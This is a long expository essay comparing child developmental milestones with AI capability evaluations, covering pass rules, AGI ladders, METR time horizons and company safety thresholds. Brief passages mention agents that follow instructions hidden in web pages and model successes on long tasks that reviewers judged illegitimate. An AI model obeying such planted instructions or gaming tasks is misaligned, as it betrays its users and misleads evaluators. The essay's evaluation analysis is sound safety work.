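If missing a delay is nine times as bad as an unnecessary questionnaire, a doctor should hand out the questionnaire whenever the chance of a delay is above 10%. If the next step is a long and expensive assessment, an unnecessary one is worse ($F$ is larger), so she should want more evidence first.

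Changing the cut-off usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Sheldrick, Marakovitz and colleagues, in *Comparative Accuracy of Developmental Screening Questionnaires*, compared three questionnaires with full developmental tests. Among children aged about three and a half to five and a half, the Ages & Stages Questionnaire caught 23.5% of those with mild delays and correctly cleared 92.1% of those without. PEDS, another of the three, caught 61.8% and cleared 73.7%. In a group of 100 children of whom 20 had mild delays, Ages & Stages would find about 5 of the 20 and raise about 6 false alarms, while PEDS would find about 12 and raise about 21. Neither questionnaire was better in both respects, though the detection rates are rough (the 23.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%).

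*Differentiating Transient From Persistent Developmental Delays in a Nationwide Infant Cohort* (Bilu, Amit and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of changing only the rule for when doctors act, while keeping the pass rule and the cut-off the same. Israeli clinics refer a child who fails a milestone at an age when 95% of children pass it. Of 529,797 infants tested at 9 to 12 months, 7.1% failed at least one milestone by this rule. Nurses retested most of the infants who failed in their second year, and 25% of those retested failed at least one of the later milestones.

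The researchers asked how well a doctor could pick out that 25% by counting the areas of development in which an infant had failed. They used three areas: language and social skills, large movements, and fine movements. Their published rates work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 infants who had failed something and came back:

| Refer infants who failed in | Referred | Failed again later | Passed later | Later failures not referred |
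|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any area | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 0 |
| At least two areas | 122 | 57 | 65 | 193 |
| All three areas | 15 | 13 | 2 | 237 |

Bilu and colleagues recommend adding the strictest rule to current practice because it is right 84% of the time. However, the rule identifies only one in 20 of the infants who go on to fail again, so it can help doctors decide whom to see first but can't replace the broader rule. A second failed milestone is not a diagnosis, and the table leaves out infants who passed everything at first and fell behind later.

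### A pass rule for models

A model can attempt the same task many times in an afternoon without getting tired or learning from the earlier tries, so its pass rule has to include the number of tries. If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of single tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, ten tries give $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones:

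| Success on a single try | At least 1 of 10 | At least 6 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 97% | 11% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 60% |

The 30% model almost certainly has the ability by one rule and almost certainly lacks it by the other two.

The calculation applies to one task with a known success rate, and it can give a badly wrong result when applied to an average over many tasks. A model that always solves 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 70 also averages 30%, but ten tries won't help it with the 70. An evaluator therefore needs to record repeated tries for each task separately.

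The right pass rule depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone using a model to break into a computer knows when an attack has worked and can discard the failures, so a rule of "at least 1 success in 10 tries" can make sense, though fewer tries may be realistic if a failed attack alerts the target. The same rule is useless for a hospital that uses a model to read scans, because the hospital doesn't know which readings are wrong.

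It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it doesn't. One clear success is enough to show the ability, but ten failures in a row are only weak evidence against it, since a model with a 26% success rate would produce them about one time in 20. To be 95% sure that the success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row.

Guessing becomes a serious problem when a model has several tries. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries. A pass rule of "at least 1 of 10" therefore makes sense only for tasks that are very hard to complete by luck, such as writing a working program. For multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can use several different questions and a high pass mark. A model that guesses at random on ten questions has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right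 if each has two options, and a 0.04% chance if each has four.

The pass rule also has to cover *elicitation*, the work an evaluator does to get the best performance out of a model. This can mean rewriting the prompt, giving examples, adding tools or training the model further on similar tasks. The small Qwen model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% with different prompts, so whether it reached a milestone with an 80% pass mark would depend on the wording.

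Child testers face a milder version of this problem. Zubler and colleagues wanted skills that parents can easily see at home, but much of the available data came from standardised tests, where an examiner tries to draw the skill out. WHO's fieldworkers recorded refusals separately from failures. An evaluator should do the same when a model declines a request, because a user may find a wording that it accepts. Later discoveries don't change whether a child could walk on the day of the test, but someone may find a better prompt months after a model's release and show that it could do the task all along.

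A report that a model "passes milestone 14" needs to include the number of tries, the pass mark, the tools and the amount of elicitation. The pass mark should be fixed, not set relative to the model's own best score.

### Late children and early models

Pediatric cut-offs exist to find children who are late, so doctors don't refer a baby for walking early, at nine months. Safety evaluators mostly have the opposite concern. They want to know when a model first becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, before many people can use the model.

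A pass rule has opposite effects in the two settings, because a doctor flags children who fail and an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability flags models that pass. A lenient rule therefore gives the doctor fewer false alarms and more misses, but gives the evaluator more false alarms and fewer misses. Borrowing a strict pass rule from a child test because strictness seems cautious would make the safety test less cautious.

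The formula for when to act applies to both child and AI checklists. If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should delay the release whenever the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is above 1%. Ten failed attempts by the model can't bring that chance down to 1% unless there was already good reason to think it lacked the ability.

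An early percentile can't tell evaluators when the first model will gain an ability, because that model comes before any such percentile and its date depends on how many models there are. WHO's window for walking alone opens at 8.2 months, when 1% of healthy children can do it. But WHO's walking curve puts the first child to walk at about 249 days in a group of 100 and about 169 days in a group of 10,000, even though the median would be the same in both groups. The second estimate is hardly believable, because it relies on the far end of a curve that the researchers fitted mostly to ordinary children. At 169 days, most of WHO's children couldn't yet sit up without support. Forecasting the first dangerous model from a percentile table would require the same kind of guess, with far fewer cases to base it on.

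A low percentage also matters more for models than for children, because many people can use a single model. If only one model in 100 can find and exploit serious security flaws, its developer can still run thousands of copies, and anyone with access can use the ability. A table that reported only the ages for 75% or 90% would make this milestone look far off.

Doctors, like safety evaluators, make decisions about individuals. A doctor has to compare the child with a population because "late" has no meaning otherwise, but an evaluator can establish that a model gives working instructions for a weapon without testing any other model. The judgement about danger is therefore criterion-referenced, and so are most company safety thresholds.

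One good objection to relying on a single capable model is that it may have passed by luck. If evaluators test 100 models that all lack an ability, and each has a 2% chance of passing by accident, there is an 87% chance that at least one will pass. The first pass matters a lot, but it is also the result most likely to be a mistake. Evaluators can treat it as a screen, as pediatricians already do, and follow it with a longer test on fresh items. The developer can keep access restricted in the meantime, since waiting a week for the second test does far less harm than a wrong release.

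The other objection is that other models affect how much harm a release would cause. A new model adds little if 40 freely available models can already do the same thing, but a lot if none can. This doesn't change whether the new model has the ability, but it may change what its developer should do about it. The relevant figure here is the number of freely available models that pass, rather than the share of all models, because one capable model that anyone can download matters more than ten that their developers keep private.

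### Where percentiles remain useful

Percentiles can help an evaluator notice a broken test. Suppose that 5% of test set-ups contain a fault, such as a bad prompt or a tool that doesn't load, and that a fault makes any model fail. If 95% of models of similar general ability can do the task, the share of failures that come from a faulty set-up is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.51$$

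About half of the failures would give no information about the model. If only 20% of similar models can do the task, that share is 6%. The evaluator should therefore check the set-up and try harder to elicit the ability before recording a failure on something that nearly all the model's peers can do. This is close to the pediatric use of a percentile, because the model is "late" and that is a reason to look more closely.

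The dates by which 10% and 50% of available models pass can also show how quickly an ability spreads. Network defenders can learn from the first pass that a new kind of attack is possible, then use the later dates to estimate how soon ordinary criminals are likely to have it. The gap between closed and open models, about seven months on Epoch AI's index, is a rough guide to how much time defenders have. The lag for a particular dangerous ability could be shorter or longer, so they would need dates for that ability.

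Late arrival can also be a safety problem when the missing skill is protective. For example, an AI agent that reads web pages should ignore instructions that a stranger has hidden in them. If 90% of comparable agents pass a test of this and a new one fails, its developer has probably neglected a problem that others have fixed. But a high percentile doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe. If most agents follow hidden instructions half the time, an agent that follows them a third of the time would rank well and still be unsafe to trust with a bank account.

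## How existing AI capability ladders choose their order and thresholds

Researchers, governments and companies have published capability ladders for AI. Most compare AI systems with people instead of with other systems. This avoids norms that go out of date whenever stronger models appear, but it requires choosing which people to compare against. Few ladders come with evidence that systems reach the levels in order. The main exception is a scale from the nonprofit evaluator METR, because statisticians have checked whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

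### Levels of AGI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted a series of stages in place of that single finish line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, defined the stages by comparison with people:

| Level | Performance | Example at a narrow task |
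|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 (makes images) |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo (plays Go) |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (predicts protein shapes) |

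A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT Emerging overall but already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

Within one task, a system that reaches a higher level also meets the lower ones. A system that beats 90% of skilled adults also beats 50% of them, just as a child who walks alone can stand. The levels don't predict which tasks a system will master first. Morris and colleagues point out that the order of tasks could matter for safety, since a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning may be dangerous, but they don't propose an order.

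"Levels of AGI" makes a claim about sequence in its account of how people use AI. It lists six degrees of autonomy, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, and predicts which capability level will "unlock" each. For example, it expects an Emerging general system to be enough for a consultant that summarises documents, and a fully autonomous agent to need a Virtuoso one. An evaluator could check these predictions against what people do with AI systems.

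#### Who counts as a skilled adult

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so the researchers would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Many skills have no clear boundary between people who have them and people who don't. Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 200 can program, and a model that programs better than 100 of those 200. Among the 200 programmers, the model is at the 50th percentile and counts as Competent. Among all 1,000 adults, it beats 900 and counts as Expert. If 50 of the programmers are professionals and all of them program better than the model, it falls below Competent when compared with professionals alone.

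In general, if a share $s$ of adults have a skill, and a model beats a share $q$ of them and everyone else, its percentile among all adults is

$$(1 - s) + sq$$

For a rare skill, this is close to 100% even if the model is worse than nearly everybody who has the skill.

Morris and colleagues seem to switch their comparison group from skilled adults to people in general. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people can draw, but most people aren't skilled at drawing.

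Finding enough skilled people is also hard. As with training runs, a random sample needs 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 1%, and each skill requires a new sample. No sample can show that a system outperforms everyone.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass. It says the share will probably be very high but below 100%. A system that reaches the median on 92% of tasks would be Competent if the required share were 90%, but Emerging if it were 95%.

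#### A broader comparison group

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, changes the comparison group. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. One sample could then serve for every test. People and AI systems would get the same instructions and tools.

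The result is a profile of percentiles for ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, instead of a single level. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty separately, but if the ten scores were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten. If the scores followed bell curves and each pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would beat one in 11. By the same calculation, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, so the cut-off would exclude more than 90% of the human sample.

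### Scales based on expert judgement

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has nine AI capability ladders. More than 50 experts spent five years developing them, according to its 2025 report *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The ladders cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, object handling, and robotic intelligence.

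Each OECD ladder has five levels, with the abilities hardest for AI near the top. *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*, from the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, describes the ladders as a "developmental scale" that draws on human developmental psychology and ends at full human capacity. But ordering abilities by how hard they are for AI can give a different result from ordering them by human development, as with counting and fractions in *LEVANTE-bench*, so one scale can't always follow both.

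Each OECD level describes what AI systems can do "accurately and consistently". Unless the description gives a success rate, one expert might accept 90% and another might insist on 99.9%. The experts compared AI with the range of abilities that people use at work. The OECD acknowledges that the advanced levels often lack adequate benchmarks. Experts must then rely on their own judgement, as the CDC's panel did for the one-fifth of its milestones that had no measured pass rates.

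The OECD has since published a technical report that responds to an initial peer review by computer scientists and policymakers. Reviewers can spot a confusing description or a level that seems out of place, but testing the order would require scoring many systems separately on tasks from every level and counting how often a system passes at level 4 but fails at level 3.

In 2026 the OECD began using the ladders to estimate which jobs are most exposed to AI. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) maps the ratings to occupations, and a smaller gap between what AI can do and what an occupation requires means more exposure. Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. A total across ladders is meaningful only if every step on every ladder is the same size, so that going from level 1 to 2 in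 language is as big a step as going from level 4 to 5 in vision, and ranking abilities by difficulty doesn't establish that.

#### One score for all domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores each AI system from 0% to 100% instead of using levels. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The domains it scores come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities into broad types such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. Most IQ tests follow this theory. It describes which abilities vary together in people, but doesn't give an order in which machines should acquire them.

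*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, praises the precise comparison group in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but notes that part of the pass rule is left open, because the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. According to the review, the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues evaluated fell short because their abilities were uneven, and storing long-term memories was a prominent weakness.

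A total score depends heavily on how it treats such a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares scores under different ways of combining the domains. If $a_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and there are $n$ domains, a generalised average is

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and lower values of $p$ give weak domains more influence. Here are two imaginary systems with ten domains each:

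| System | $p = 1$ | $p$ near 0 | $p = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in nine domains, 5% in one | 72.5% | 61% | 32% |
| 60% in every domain | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The uneven system is well ahead on the ordinary average but far behind when $p = -1$. The better choice depends on how the system will be used. A system that forgets everything overnight may still be excellent at answering single questions, but it would make a poor long-term assistant.

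### METR's time horizons

METR orders tasks by how long they take people. For most of its tasks, it pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

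For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the time people need and $P$ is the model's chance of success, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The value of $\alpha$ is higher for stronger models, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability $q$ gives

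$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

At $q = 0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. It measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, and METR warns against reading it as how long a model can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, and the same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the results. The 99% horizon also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If GPT-5 instead had a constant risk of failure per minute, as Ord proposed,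 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply 44 minutes at 80% and two minutes at 99%.

The 50% horizons have risen quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The first figure is from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method. The two Claude Opus figures are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model had solved nearly every task in the set, leaving few long tasks that could show its limit. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours from that task set as unreliable.

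METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra dates from that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the figure to the news site The Information and reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

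#### Does human time give the right order?

Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI, because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI and fitted a flexible curve relating it to human time. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was barely harder than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much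 smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The analysis assumes that longer tasks are never easier for AI on average, so even if 20-minute tasks were slightly easier than three-minute ones, the curve could only be flat between them. An evaluator could use how long tasks take humans to put a five-minute task before a five-hour one, but would need results from AI systems to order tasks within the flat stretch.

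#### Problems with the human times

People typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's value instead. METR also left out people who failed, whereas WHO kept the slowest walkers in its analysis.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off by the typical difference between people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a particular model has reached an eight-hour horizon.

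*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues against a pass rule that requires the same success rate at every task length, because people also become less reliable on long tasks. If skilled people finish only half of the 16-hour tasks they start, a model that finishes half of them is as reliable as they are at that length. METR puts little weight on its records of human failures because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

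*How to game the METR plot* criticises METR's use of a logistic curve, arguing that once this shape is assumed, a new model that solves just one more task will almost automatically appear to continue the trend. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

The ladder's widest gap is probably in the kinds of task it covers. Most of its tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that, in METR's November update, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a one-week horizon on software may still fail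 a much shorter task that requires judgement, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Company safety thresholds

AI companies set safety thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used numbered levels inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. A laboratory's biosafety level depends on how dangerous its germs are, not on the order in which scientists will study them. Anthropic's levels likewise ranked dangers by severity and matched each to a set of precautions.

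OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds separately for different dangers, so a model can reach a threshold for cyberattacks without first reaching one for chemical weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

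These thresholds are mostly criterion-referenced, but some include a comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is met when a model helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would, relative to how they worked in 2024. One of Google DeepMind's levels is reached when AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates. OpenAI's norm can't drift because the comparison is fixed at 2024, while Google DeepMind's use of "substantially" leaves more to the company's judgement.

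#### Anthropic's AI research threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated AI research. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI-driven progress at twice the normal pace, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling due only to more staff or computing power does not count.

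Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on which pace counts as normal. Epoch AI's index isn't Anthropic's own measure, but it gives a rough illustration. The recent rate of 14 points a year is already more than double the earlier rate of 6, but if the recent rate is the baseline, progress would have to reach 28 points a year to count as doubled. In its policy, Anthropic tries to limit this freedom to choose a baseline by comparing the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

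On 10 November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner quotes it as stating that Anthropic had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold concerns the pace of research as well as the ability of any one model.

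A child passes a milestone only by showing the skill, but Anthropic has a good reason to allow forecasts. Benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so safeguards could arrive late if the company waited for proof. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

METR had access to Anthropic's full August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The November decision is harder to assess because Anthropic hasn't published some of its forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check them. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't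 state which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Reaching the threshold does not stop development. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and systematically test whether its models are aligned. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own.

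Anthropic sets goals for some safeguards much like capability milestones, each with a description and a target date. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one such goal, an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards. To pass, the method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. A company can use dates like these to check whether its safeguards are keeping up with its models.

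| Ladder | Source of the order | Comparison group | Pass rule | Has anyone tested the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Percentiles, so each level includes those below | Adults who have the skill | Reach the percentile on most tasks, exact share undecided | True by definition within a task, no order across tasks |
| OECD indicators | Experts' view of what is hard for AI | Human abilities used at work | Performs "accurately and consistently" | Peer review of the indicators |
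| *A Definition of AGI* | None, since it gives a total score | A well-educated adult | 100% counts as AGI | No order to test |
| METR's time horizons | Time that people need | Skilled professionals new to the project | 50% or 80% predicted success | Yes: broadly right, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes |
| Company safety thresholds | Severity of the danger | None, or the company's own staff or past progress | The company's judgement, which may include forecasts | No order claimed between different dangers |

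## Building an ordered checklist for models: a worked example

An evaluator could build an ordered checklist in eight steps:

1. Define each skill and its pass rule.
2. Mark the skills that should come first because a later task contains them.
3. Test many models on every skill, even the ones that look too hard for them.
4. Look for reversals and retest the models involved.
5. Keep only the parts of the order that survive.
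6. Choose a clock.
7. Collect norms on that clock and report the usual range for each skill.
8. Decide separately which results should lead to action.

The example below works through these steps with invented skills, invented models and invented results.

### Skills and expected dependencies

Suppose a company wants to track AI agents that work with a folder of 500 business reports. Its evaluator chooses five skills:

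| Skill | Task |
|---|---|
| Read | Give a fact from a named page |
| Calculate | Work out the percentage change between two figures on a named page |
| Search | Find the right report in the folder and give a fact from it |
| Cross-check | Find two reports in the folder that contradict each other, and quote both |
| Analyse | Find two annual reports in the folder and work out the percentage change in sales |

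The pass rule is the same for every skill. The agent gets 20 fresh versions of the task, with one try at each and no hints, and must get at least 18 right.

Some of the order follows from how the evaluator wrote the tasks. *Cross-check* contains *search*, and *analyse* contains both *search* and *calculate*. Every task involves reading a page, so *read* should come first. The tasks don't determine the order of *search* and *calculate*.

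A model may not follow the steps the evaluator intended, as with Liu and colleagues' composite tasks. A model that has memorised a famous company's sales growth could pass the "analyse" item without searching or calculating, so the evaluator should fill the folder with reports on made-up companies.

"Prerequisite" can also have a weaker meaning. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues describe, an arrow from skill A to skill B means that training on A reduces the data a model needs to learn B. A then helps but isn't required, like belly crawling in babies.

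### Results from ten models

The evaluator tests ten models on all five skills, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

| Models | Read | Calculate | Search | Cross-check | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C and C2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

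Suppose the evaluator first guesses that the skills form a single sequence, in the order of the columns. Only models F and G don't fit this order. F passes four skills. On a perfect Guttman scale these would be the first four, so two of its results count as errors. G also has two errors. With 4 errors in 50 responses, the coefficient of reproducibility is 0.92, above the customary minimum of 0.90.

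There is no strict order between calculate and search in these data. Eight of the ten models pass each skill. Only D can calculate but not search, and only G can search but not calculate. Swapping the two skills lowers the coefficient to 0.88, but the whole difference comes from D. G has two errors in either order because it also passes cross-check without calculate.

The 0.92 also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose A2, B2 and C2 are lightly fine-tuned copies of A, B and C, so they add little independent evidence. Removing them leaves seven models and 35 responses but still 4 errors, so the coefficient falls to 0.886, below the customary minimum.

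### Checking whether the reversals are real

Chance may explain the results for F and G. Suppose the single line is correct, and a model has a 5% chance of failing a test of a skill it has. F would then be a model with all five skills that failed cross-check by chance, and G a model with four skills that failed calculate by chance.

A slip on a model's most advanced skill only makes the model look weaker. A slip on any earlier skill produces a visible reversal, and the ten models would have 26 chances for that to happen. If slips are independent, the probability of at least two reversals is

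$$1 - 0.95^{26} - 26 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{25} \approx 0.38$$

Two odd rows are therefore not enough to reject the line, so the evaluator needs to test again. *Exploration Space Theory* (2026) describes a standard model for judging such results. The model assigns each skill one rate for careless failures and another for lucky passes, then applies Bayes' rule.

Take G's failure at calculate. Suppose 90% of models that can search and cross-check can also calculate, and that a model without the skill passes by luck 1% of the time. After one failure, the probability that G lacks the skill is

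$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.99}{0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69$$

A second failure on fresh tasks raises it to about 98%.

The evaluator should retest D too, even though its results fit the expected order. D's failure at search might also be a slip, and it is the only evidence that a model can calculate without being able to search. Retesting only the models that break the expected order would correct chance results that contradict the order but not those that support it, so the order would look better than it is.

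### The order that survives

Suppose D, F and G all get the same results again. The evaluator now keeps "X before Y" only if the tasks were built that way and no model passes Y without X. Calculate no longer has a fixed place relative to search or cross-check, and neither do cross-check and analyse relative to each other. This partial order remains, with later skills higher up:

```
  cross-check       analyse
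         \           /   \
           \       /       \
             \   /           \
             search        calculate
                 \           /
                   \       /
                     \   /
                      read
```

The results support this diagram only weakly. A model that passed cross-check without being able to search would show that cross-check doesn't require search, but only two models in the sample, D and E, can't search. Both fail cross-check, but so do half of all the models, so D and E would both fail 22% of the time even if the skills were unrelated. For analyse, which seven of the ten models fail, that chance is 47%. No model fails read, so we can't tell from these results whether read has to come first.

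Most of the evidence for the diagram therefore comes from the design of the tasks. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of models without search can cross-check, the evaluator would need to test 59 models without search and see all of them fail.

### Prerequisites that don't form a line

*Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) surveys *knowledge space theory*, a mathematical theory of skills that have prerequisites but no single sequence. Doignon and Falmagne introduced the theory in 1985 because they found test scores too coarse. They try to identify a student's *knowledge state*, the exact set of problem types the student has mastered, instead of giving the student a number.

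Only some sets are possible states. If $q \preceq r$ means that anyone who has mastered $r$ has also mastered $q$, then a set $K$ is a state only when

$$r \in K \text{ and } q \preceq r \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \in K$$

Five skills can form 32 sets. A single line allows six of them, from no skills to all five. The diagram above allows nine, and the ten models show seven of these. The two missing sets are no skills at all and only reading and searching. The evaluator could look for models with either set. A model with one of the 23 sets the diagram forbids would show that the diagram is wrong.

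The theory also distinguishes between learners with the same total score. C and G each have three skills, but C could gain cross-check or analyse next, while G would have to gain calculate before analyse. Doignon and Falmagne call the skills that a learner could add immediately the *outer fringe* of the learner's state, and the skills the learner could have added last the *inner fringe*. Under the theory's assumptions, the two fringes together identify the state completely, so a report can list two short sets instead of hundreds of skills.

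This works well for teaching. The ALEKS system, which millions of students have used, applies the theory to subjects such as beginning algebra, with up to 650 problem types and many millions of possible states. It finds a student's state in 25 to 35 questions. Doignon and Falmagne report that students who try to learn a problem type from their outer fringe succeed about 93% of the time. Building such a structure took huge amounts of assessment data, and no comparable result exists for AI models. Also, a student in ALEKS studies the next problem type, while a developer may train a model on everything at once.

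A partial order still can't describe a skill with alternative prerequisites. In one of Doignon and Falmagne's examples, students can reach "graphing a line given its equation" either through graphing integer functions or through multiplying binomials and dividing expressions with exponents.

A model might similarly analyse sales either by calculating or by using a spreadsheet. Some models could then analyse sales without being able to calculate, and others without being able to use a spreadsheet. A partial order would have to drop both prerequisites, which would wrongly imply that a model with neither skill could analyse sales. Knowledge space theory avoids this by listing several sets of prerequisites for one skill and requiring only one of them.

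### Putting the milestones on one scale

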